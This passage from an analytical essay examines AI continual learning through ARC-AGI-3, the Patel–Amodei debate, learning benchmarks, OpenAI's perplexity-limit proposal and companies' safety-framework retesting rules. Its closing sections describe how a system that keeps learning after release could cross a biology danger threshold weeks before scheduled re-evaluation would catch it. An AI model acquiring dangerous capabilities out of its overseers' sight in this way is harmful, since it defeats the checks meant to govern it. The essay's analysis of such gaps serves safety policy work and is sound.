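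The higher score makes sense under a learner definition, because people in the tests kept their memories between moves and employers will buy the whole system, which is also why Burnell and colleagues want to test it whole. The lower score is more useful for comparing one company's model with another's. Neither measures exactly how fast a system learns, since 62.7 per cent could mean that it finished every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or that it matched people on 63 per cent of the games and made no progress in the rest. The second is probably closer to the truth, because the foundation found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

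### Training on similar games

A developer that expects its model to face ARC-AGI-3 can make thousands of similar games and train on them. In Chollet's terms, this gives the model skill through priors. His formula would lower the model's score to account for this, but the benchmark can't, because it counts only the actions in the game at hand, not what the model learned before. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than people are born with. Every large language model has far more, so the benchmark works only if the games are so unfamiliar that the extra knowledge doesn't help.

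The foundation believes that training on similar material had already made its earlier puzzles a weaker test. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 with green, as the puzzles' color code does, although the instructions never mentioned the code or the benchmark. The foundation says that the model's exposure to such material could have been accidental or deliberate.

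It took several precautions with ARC-AGI-3:

- Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the foundation never reports scores on them as official results.
- The 110 private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less.
- The foundation holds back 55 of the private games from commercial testing altogether and uses them for its prize contest, because running the other 55 through companies' servers carries a small risk of leaks.
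- Every model gets the same short instructions, and the official leaderboard excludes harnesses that contain strategies for the benchmark.

These measures make it hard to train on the exact games, but they can't stop a company from training on similar ones, since the foundation doesn't see the training data. The Decoder noted in July that Anthropic had developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, although three games had been public since a preview in July 2025. It cited results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 could state the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on that type of game, though his results can't show what Anthropic did.

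Practice on similar games doesn't make a result worthless. People who have played many puzzle games are probably better at new ones, and the foundation didn't exclude them from its tests. If training on games made a model better at exploring anything unfamiliar, the model would be a better learner. But it may have become better only at games on coloured grids. The best check is to test it on something its developer could not have expected. Ning did this, but with only one benchmark, which covers Opus 5 and not Astra.

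### Learning a game and learning a job

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of AGI. "We are not claiming that it is AGI," it wrote, and it pointed out that it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the world. The foundation defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires *any* skill a human can acquire. Some people will see its position as moving the goalposts, since Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did, but 55 games on a grid are a very small sample of the skills the definition covers.

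ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn something new quickly, without instructions and from little experience. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old has to do this on the first day at work, as part of the job. In 2025 Sutskever complained that models needed far more practice than people, but at least on these games, Astra needs less than people do, not counting its training before release.

The games don't test whether the learning lasts. A successful human attempt at a game took about eight minutes. Learning an office job in six months, as the Pupil does, takes about 1,000 working hours, or some 7,500 times as long. Compaction would have to summarise the record hundreds of times over those months, and an eight-minute game can't show what those summaries would leave out. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page describes the Standard harness as carrying notes through a single game, and the model's weights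 don't change. Astra could get 99.9 per cent here and still score zero on the storage tests in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which begin a new session before asking any questions.

Chollet's 2019 formula has the same gap. For simplicity, he assumed that the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, although he noted that one could extend the formula to a learner that carries skills from one task to the next. Jobs constantly require this kind of carryover. A bookkeeper who has closed the accounts for January does February faster, and one who moves to a new firm doesn't have to relearn what an invoice is.

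Jobs also give worse feedback. In ARC-AGI-3 the level ends when the player wins, so a wrong theory about the rules soon fails. A bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule may not find out until an audit the following year, and may then have to work out which of several hundred entries was wrong. Tests in which models learn from workplace documents are closer to real jobs, but they too cover hours of work, not months.

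The foundation could adapt its games to test for lasting learning by having a system play thirty games that share some mechanics, over several weeks, and checking whether it needs fewer actions in the later ones. The foundation would have to bring the same human testers back for several sessions for a fair comparison, and decide how many of its own notes a model may keep. ARC Prize has named other priorities for its next benchmarks, namely open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

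## Patel and Amodei on whether AI must learn on the job

Games that take a few minutes can't show whether a system keeps learning over months of work, but perhaps an AI doesn't need to. Its developer could teach it so much before release that it would have little left to learn in any particular job and could read up on the rest. The learner definition would then describe people well but exclude the kind of AI that takes over their work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops Claude, argued along these lines to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Patel had concluded the opposite the year before, after trying to use language models for some of his staff's work.

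### Patel's saxophone students

Patel published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025, almost six months before he interviewed Sutskever. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce the podcast. He wanted them to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips worth posting and write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks are short and their inputs and outputs are text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten.

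A new human editor might also start at five, but Patel could tell the editor what he disliked, and six months later the editor would be much better. With a model, he could only keep rewording the instructions. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, and less because they are clever.

He compared his position to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play, because learning takes blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting.

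The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Patel's students are beginners, whereas a language model has had an enormous amount of practice with text. A professional saxophonist who joins a band for one night can manage with a page of notes on its arrangements, and a locum doctor can treat patients on the first morning by reading their records. Notes work well for someone who has the skill and lacks only the particulars. So the strength of Patel's argument depends on how much of a job consists of particulars that somebody could write down.

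Patel's better evidence is about taste. When he wrote an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the result. It then started to make good suggestions, but by the next session it had lost what it had picked up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compacts long sessions into summaries. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

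Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on each white-collar task to automate them all within five years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

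In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler dismissed Patel's trouble as a "Skill Issue" and thought it unsurprising after only a hundred hours of tinkering. Patel may well have written poor instructions. But better ones would only raise the level at which a tool starts, and Patel was complaining that the tool didn't improve from there.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more serious objection in a comment under the essay. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regarded these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. The models of mid-2025 failed at programming tasks that take a person three hours,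 which he attributed to confusion or difficulty carrying out long tasks. He guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people, because developers can make up for inefficient learning with vast amounts of practice.

### Amodei's two substitutes for experience

Patel raised the problem again in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that it is puzzling how much more text models need than people do. He attributes this to models starting from random weights, while evolution has already shaped a baby's brain. He therefore places pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, it is misleading to compare a model's whole training with a teenager's fifteen years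 of learning.

He thinks two things may together replace most of what an employee learns on the job.

Amodei argues that broad training helps models generalise. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction and coped badly with other text. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it would continue the pattern without having seen that exact problem before, though Amodei described the results as "not great". He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from maths contests to a wide range of tasks. He said the aim is for the model to generalise, and that developers don't need to cover every skill.

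The other is in-context learning, which he described as like human learning on the job but a little weaker and shorter-term. A model can read a million tokens at once, which he estimated would take a person days or weeks. His example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model reads the code before it starts, and Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase isn't among the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the codebase is a written record of the work, and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because it meant that the model could learn everything the engineer had to learn just by reading the code.

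How much a model can learn by reading depends partly on the size of its context. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An employee who did nothing but read for the 1,000 working hours in half a year would take in about 20 million tokens. Real employees read less than that, and much of what they read isn't worth keeping, but the estimate suggests that a context big enough to hold half a year of a job might have to be ten or twenty times larger than today's. Amodei said that making contexts longer is an engineering problem, not a research problem. Patel pointed out that contexts had stayed about the same size for two years and that users report worse results when they fill them. Amodei thought this could happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it sells.

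They also discussed Patel's example of a video editor who spends months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei expects a model to do this job by using a computer as a person would. It would watch the old interviews, read what people wrote about them, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, with roughly even odds, which means between February 2027 and February 2029. Patel's forecast for nearly the same event is 2032.

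Patel assumes that an experienced employee's value comes mostly from what they learned on the job, and that notes can't convey much of it. He would be wrong if a model with fixed weights and good records edited his videos as well as someone who had worked for him for six months, or if companies automated far more than a quarter of white-collar work without any progress in continual learning.

Amodei assumes that broad training carries over to tasks the model wasn't trained on, that a model can read or ask about most of what a new employee learns, and that models can use very long contexts well. If a model with access to all of Patel's records still did worse than his editor in early 2029, at least one of these assumptions would be doubtful, although Amodei could fairly say that he had given only even odds. He said that breadth and context "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country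 of geniuses in a data center, but that he didn't know for sure.

The dispute may never be tested directly. Amodei also said there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. If they do, and the resulting system edits Patel's videos perfectly, that result will not show whether a model that does not keep learning could have done the same.

### Learning new rules from a document

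Amodei's second substitute is easier to test, because researchers can write a document that no model has seen and check how well a model uses it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CL-bench* with 500 documents and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of an imaginary country. They also altered real material and used knowledge too obscure to appear much in training data. Models solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks without the documents. With them, the ten models tested solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent.

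In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asked it to send hazardous goods in gusty wind using a command that skipped the safety checks. It correctly refused, because the command wasn't in the manual. But its alternative left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required and didn't fill in which drone was flying where. It met two of the four criteria and so failed the task.

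These scores understate the models' performance because an answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and a task has 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, independently, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. So GPT-5.1 may have learned most of what was in the documents and still made at least one mistake in three out of four tasks. Such an assistant is useful to a bookkeeper who checks its work, but a firm would not let it do the accounts unsupervised.

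The models did best where the document stated the rules outright. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, but only about 17 per cent of those on observational records, where it had to find the regularity itself. Much of what people learn at work also has to be worked out from experience, such as that a certain customer always pays late in August, because nobody writes it down. All the models did worse with longer documents, though the average input was only about 10,000 tokens, a hundredth of the context Amodei was counting on. These models were from late 2025, and those of a year later would probably do better.

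### What memory adds

A document test gives the model the right document. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) instead has models find the useful knowledge themselves as they work through a series of related problems. In one series, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which has obscure table names and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The model may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the model has learned is out of date.

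Each system ran the series twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once starting fresh on every problem. The researchers then worked out how much of the possible improvement the memory had delivered:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it would have gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25 per cent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole work record in context, had an average gain of 25.4 per cent across six kinds of work, including sales forecasting and poker. When it could keep only a notepad, its gain was 18.2 per cent. With the same restriction, GPT-5.4's gain fell from 20.1 to 7.8 per cent. Astra also did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on notes.

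Memory could also do harm, because the models often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback had shown it was wrong. On a series of disease studies, no system found the pattern that experts had judged learnable, and coincidences in the data seem to have misled them. The best method keeps everything, so it will work on long jobs only while everything still fits. Each series in this benchmark had tens of problems, about as many as a bookkeeper handles in a week.

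Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran a similar comparison on machine learning research tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or traffic. They tested five agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Each agent had 30 minutes per task to run experiments and choose a solution, which the researchers scored on hidden data. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, while the other started each task without them.

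After a quarter of the time, the copies with memory led by an average of 24 points out of 100. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Much of the early lead probably came from the scoring, which gives an agent zero until it submits something that works. Kimi K3 reached that point about nine minutes sooner with memory.

This result supports Amodei's view, with some reservations. A model can start a machine-learning task knowing nothing about the previous ones and do almost as well as if it remembered them. But machine learning's methods are public and every experiment returns a score, so a general expert can find the answer from scratch. Speed also matters in most workplaces, where an employer would rather pay someone who needs ten minutes than someone who needs twenty. Qin and colleagues ran most of the comparisons only once, though three repeats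 with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

### Evidence from work

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a chip company uses an old processor design. The model works out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, tests and adapts those fixes, and finally writes notices for customers who already bought the faulty version. The model has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Its weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes and files.

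The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 42 per cent of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 24 of the 120 tasks. One failure ends a task, and the assignments it never reached count as failures. The pass rates imply that it attempted 349 assignments and passed 253 of them, or 72 per cent. Its pass rate did not fall steadily as a task went on. Of the assignments it reached, it passed 79 per cent of the first, 62 per cent of the second, 76 per cent of the third, 67 per cent of the fourth and 80 per cent of the fifth. The later rates somewhat overstate its ability, because the tasks it was still working on were probably the easier ones. Even so, the low total comes largely from occasional failures that ended tasks early.

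The system failed a fifth of the first assignments, which supports Greenblatt, because it had no earlier work in the task to learn from. In a second trial, every system got a hint about the general area of its mistake after a failure, and another attempt. The typical gain was 5.3 percentage points, although Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13. People would presumably gain more from being told where they went wrong, which was Patel's complaint, but the CLE Team didn't separate the effect of the hint from that of the extra attempt. The team also notes that only a comparison with a system whose memory is reset before each task would show how much the models carry over between tasks.

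In his interview with Amodei, Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers worked on software projects they already knew well, with and without AI tools. They felt more productive with the tools, but by Patel's account they were about 20 per cent less productive. His own theory would explain this, because the programmers had local knowledge that the models lacked. But the tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic are unambiguous, and estimated that programming models speed up its work by 15 to 20 per cent overall, compared with about 5 per cent six months earlier. There is reason to doubt his estimate, since his company sells the tools and the programmers in the study had also been sure of their gains. But he also said that he has "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're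 not", and Anthropic has something at stake if he is wrong, because it lets its engineers hand over whole programs to the models.

### Expert scores from models with fixed weights

The same models do much better in mathematics than these modest results might suggest. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems, and its fourth tier contains the hardest, at the level of professional research. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that collects benchmark results, reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 of 41 problems in this tier (82.9 per cent). In September, OpenAI reported a score of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra when it announced the model. The table's figures for work-like tests come from the same newsletter for Sol and from Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* for Astra.

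| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Research-level maths with definite answers | 82.9% | 98% |
| Mercor APEX | Professional work | 40.0% | – |
| Senior SWE-bench | Programming at the level of a senior engineer | 24.4% | 36.8% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Building financial models in spreadsheets | – | 15.8% |

The maths scores are evidence against the view that a system must learn as people do to become an expert. With their weights fixed, these models can solve problems that most mathematicians could not. The problems are unpublished, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers.

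Sutskever never quite claimed otherwise, since he compared current models to a student with 10,000 hours of practice, who is a real expert. A high score in a subject with almost unlimited practice material also doesn't show whether models generalise worse than people do. But the scores are some evidence against his forecast that current methods will "peter out", because they show how far those methods go when a developer can check the answers.

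Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of training. The knowledge is in books, the problem states everything the solver needs, and a program can often mark the answer, so a developer can set millions of exercises and score them reliably. Amodei made the same distinction. He was very confident about tasks whose results can be verified, but had a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that people get good at both kinds of task, so the distinction suggests that models don't really generalise. Amodei answered that he already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to the others.

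The table doesn't show whether Patel or Amodei is right. Astra's 15.8 per cent on financial models doesn't support Patel, because the principles of financial modelling are in textbooks and nobody needs six months at a particular firm to learn them. Astra must be failing for some other reason, perhaps because the tasks are long and one wrong cell spoils the result. So a low score on a test of office work doesn't show that the model needed to learn on the job. Showing that requires comparing the same system with and without experience, as Asawa and Qin and their colleagues did.

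### Which jobs favour which side

The two features of a job that seem to matter most are whether the knowledge it requires is written down and how soon anyone can tell whether the work is good.

| | The result is clear within days | The result is unclear for months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Public or written knowledge** | Solving a maths problem, writing software to a specification | Advising on a new law that no court has interpreted |
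| **Local, mostly unwritten knowledge** | Editing one presenter's interviews, scheduling a repair firm's vans | Looking after a charity's largest donors |

Amodei's case is strongest for the jobs in the top left. Developers can train models for these jobs in advance, a model can read whatever is specific to the customer, and experience mainly saves time, as it did in Qin and colleagues' research tasks. If most paid work were like this, the Expert would arrive before the Pupil, and few employers would care that the Expert couldn't learn on the job.

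Patel's case is strongest for jobs like editing his interviews. The presenter knows at once whether he likes a cut, so a human editor gets plenty of feedback and improves quickly. A model with fixed weights improves only as far as its notes allow, and training it in advance doesn't help much because the skill depends partly on the tastes of one presenter and one audience.

When results take years to appear, people also learn slowly, and their advantage over a model is probably smaller than it looks. A fundraiser may never find out which lunch persuaded a donor to leave the charity a house. A model could well match an average fundraiser's judgment on its first day, but it would not know that the donor's late husband had quarrelled with the charity's chairman unless somebody had recorded it.

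Most jobs mix these types. A bookkeeper applies published tax rules, which a model already knows, and uses a chart of accounts, which it can quickly read. She also knows that the warehouse manager rounds his stock figures up, which is not in any file. An employer who wanted to rely on a fixed model could start recording such things, and Patel himself told Amodei that an AI can read a company's whole message history in minutes. Such records would make some jobs fit Amodei's view better. They would help least with things the bookkeeper notices without being able to say how.

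## OpenAI's perplexity proposal and the safety thresholds of AI companies

A firm that hires a learner wants it to improve, but improvement after release is a safety problem for the company that built it, because the system may pick up dangerous skills it lacked during testing. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Most thresholds concern one kind of danger, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general kind of threshold that all developers would share, based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

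### How perplexity works

Perplexity uses the same error as pre-training, −log p. Testers take text that was not in the training data, note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the errors over all n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose an email continues with "invoices are overdue", and a model gave these words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

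In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, measured on OpenAI's own code. Base models are models that have been pre-trained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The perplexities in this table assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
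|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | "Transformative" abilities that he cannot specify |

The differences look small because they are averages over every token, and much of any program is easy to predict. Most of the improvement probably comes from a minority of tokens that require the model to understand what the program is for.

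Pachocki thinks that pre-training creates a model's intelligence and that later stages, including reinforcement learning, mostly bring it out. He argues that benchmarks stop being useful over time, since the tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, while perplexity has guided research throughout. He also expects AI to speed up research on pre-training, perhaps as soon as 2027. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, described the worry as a loop in which clever ideas lower perplexity and models with lower perplexity produce more of them.

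Pachocki wants developers to agree on a minimum perplexity, along with limits on other measurements, that none will pass until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of sufficient progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow. OpenAI's accompanying statement adds that the limits should govern how smart a superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

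Perplexity is poorly suited to comparisons with people. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English text and estimated their uncertainty at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, but nobody has a similar figure for people reading OpenAI's code. Current models can almost certainly predict that code better than most people could, so perplexity cannot be used to place human intelligence on the scale.

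### The reactions

Sam Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Others welcomed the data but were less sure about the limits. Reuters pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki also didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

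The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has started to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate and about three years at the older one.

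Much of the change may have a mundane explanation. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. This would produce a sudden fall that need not continue. Pachocki's account is similar. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

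The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, drew attention to the flat part of the graph, where the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although OpenAI released the two models almost three years apart. GPT-4's successors improved greatly over most of that period, and GPT-5 got more than twice GPT-4's total on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard. Nearly all of this progress must have come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason before they answer. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

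The most serious weakness of perplexity as the basis for a limit seems to be that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company that reached the agreed number could stop pre-training, move its computing power to reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable. Other measurements would be needed to detect this, and nobody has said which ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI by publishing his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers perplexity an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He too stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

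Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, work differently, which changes the score. Suppose a second tokenizer cuts "invoices are overdue" into six pieces, and a model gives each piece a probability of 1/2. The probability of the whole phrase is 1/64, the same as before, but the perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* therefore limits such comparisons to models tested on the same data with the same tokenization.

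Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, proposed reporting bits per byte instead. The phrase takes 6 bits to predict (1 + 2 + 3) and is 20 characters long, so it averages 0.3 bits per byte however it is split into tokens. Microsoft could already compare its models directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test data. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman said was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most rivals won't have access to OpenAI's code, and a shared test set would be useless once somebody had trained on it.

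### What it would miss in a fast learner

Perplexity does partly reflect a model's ability to learn. As a model reads a long document, it picks up the names, the style and the rules, so it usually predicts the end better than the beginning. This in-context learning lowers its average error.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning directly, by subtracting a model's average error on the 50th token of a text from its average error on the 500th. A more negative result means that the model gained more from reading. Larger models made smaller errors at both positions, but the difference stayed at about −0.4 in all but the smallest models. This means that a model gave the right token about one and a half times the probability at the later position. So, at least for the models of 2022, a better perplexity did not mean that a model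 learned more from the text between those two points.

Imagine the Expert and the Pupil reading a manual for an unfamiliar machine. The Expert knows a lot about machines in general but learns nothing from the manual. The Pupil starts out worse but learns as it reads.

| Part of the manual | Expert's average error | Pupil's average error |
|---|---|---|
| First chapter | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Second chapter | 0.8 | 0.9 |
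| Third chapter | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fourth chapter | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Whole manual** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

The two have the same perplexity on the manual, although the Pupil's log error is half the other's by the end. If the testers used only the first two chapters, the Pupil would look worse, with an average error of 1.1. If the manual had twenty chapters and the Pupil's error stayed at 0.4 from the fourth onward, its average would be 0.48. So testers who want perplexity to reflect learning need long texts about things the model doesn't already know, and should publish the errors for the early and late parts separately.

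OpenAI's published score is a single average on its own code. A model like Sutskever's fifteen-year-old might never have programmed. If it typically gave the right token a probability of 5 per cent, its log-perplexity would be about 3.0, far worse than GPT-3.5's 0.99. A limit at 0.70 would not apply to it, however fast it could learn to program. It might reach the limit after a year as a programmer, but the company would have released it long before then.

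Pachocki could fairly answer that no such system exists. The models companies build start with an enormous amount of pre-training, and among them, those with lower perplexity have learned better. GPT-3, for example, could learn a task from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not. A shared measure for the next two years doesn't have to work for a kind of AI that nobody has announced. But if Safe Superintelligence or another company builds a system that needs much less data, perplexity will underrate it.

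A variant of the test would count learning that changes the weights. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, Krause and colleagues (2018) let a network adjust its weights to each stretch of test text after predicting it, which lowered its perplexity on standard collections of news and Wikipedia text. This method would be a reasonable way to score a model that keeps learning, if the text were long enough for the model to learn something.

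### When companies test again

Companies' existing frameworks set thresholds for particular dangers. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could give a person with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, "Critical", is for models that could open up entirely new ways of causing severe harm. OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under this version, did not reach High in any of the three categories. Eleven months later, OpenAI released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High ability in cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

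Companies test a model before release and again when something changes. Their rules differ on what counts as a change.

| Framework | What leads to a new evaluation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new or updated release that might plausibly reach a threshold, or a significant change such as letting customers fine-tune the model |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Four times as much effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
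| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 (May 2024) | An aim to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) | Repeated early-warning tests, with an alert set low enough to go off before the next round |

Effective computing power means computing power adjusted for better training methods, so a company that doubles both its chips and the efficiency of its methods has four times as much.

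None of these rules lists learning by the released system as a reason to test again. They cover changes made by the developer or a customer. OpenAI's rule comes closest to covering the fifteen-year-old at release, because turning on continual learning would be a significant change to the product. But once the company had approved that change, the rule would require nothing further when a copy learned something dangerous.

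The regular schedules are more useful here. A test every six months will eventually catch a skill that the system has acquired by itself, provided that the company tests a copy that has been in use rather than a stored one. Anthropic's version 2.2 also asked testers to forecast informally whether further training would raise the results before the next full round. That rule is sensible for a system that keeps learning, although Anthropic wrote it with the company's own improvements to the model in mind.

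All three companies try to find out what a determined person could get a model to do, so they give it tools and a good harness, and often test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. These tests cover what a model can do when it reads a document or keeps notes for a few hours during the test, but not what it could do after two months in a laboratory.

A company may also learn only from the effects that it has crossed a threshold. In November 2026 METR published a long study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. This was her judgment, not Anthropic's, but it was based on how the models had changed the company's work over months, which no test on release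 day could have shown.

### A biology threshold that a learner crosses in its sixth week

Suppose a company tests the Pupil on 100 practical biology problems and requires strong safeguards for any system that solves at least 60. The Pupil solves 35 on release day, so the company sells it without those safeguards, and a vaccine maker puts it to work in a laboratory. This kind of work can raise its score to at most 95, and each week the Pupil closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

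| Weeks of work | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 2 | 46 |
| 4 | 56 |
| 5 | 59.6 |
| 6 | 63 |
| 8 | 69 |
| 26 | 91 |

The Pupil crosses the threshold during its sixth week. If the company tests again after six months, it will find a score of 91, about twenty weeks after the crossing. Nobody has done anything wrong under a rule about current skill, since the release-day test was accurate and the vaccine maker wanted its assistant to get better at biology.

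An early-warning alert would help only if the company set it very low. The Pupil starts at 35, so an alert at 50 would give no warning on release day. An alert below 35 would, but it would also go off for a fixed model that scores 36 and will never improve. A single margin can't suit both systems, because the right margin depends on how fast the system learns.

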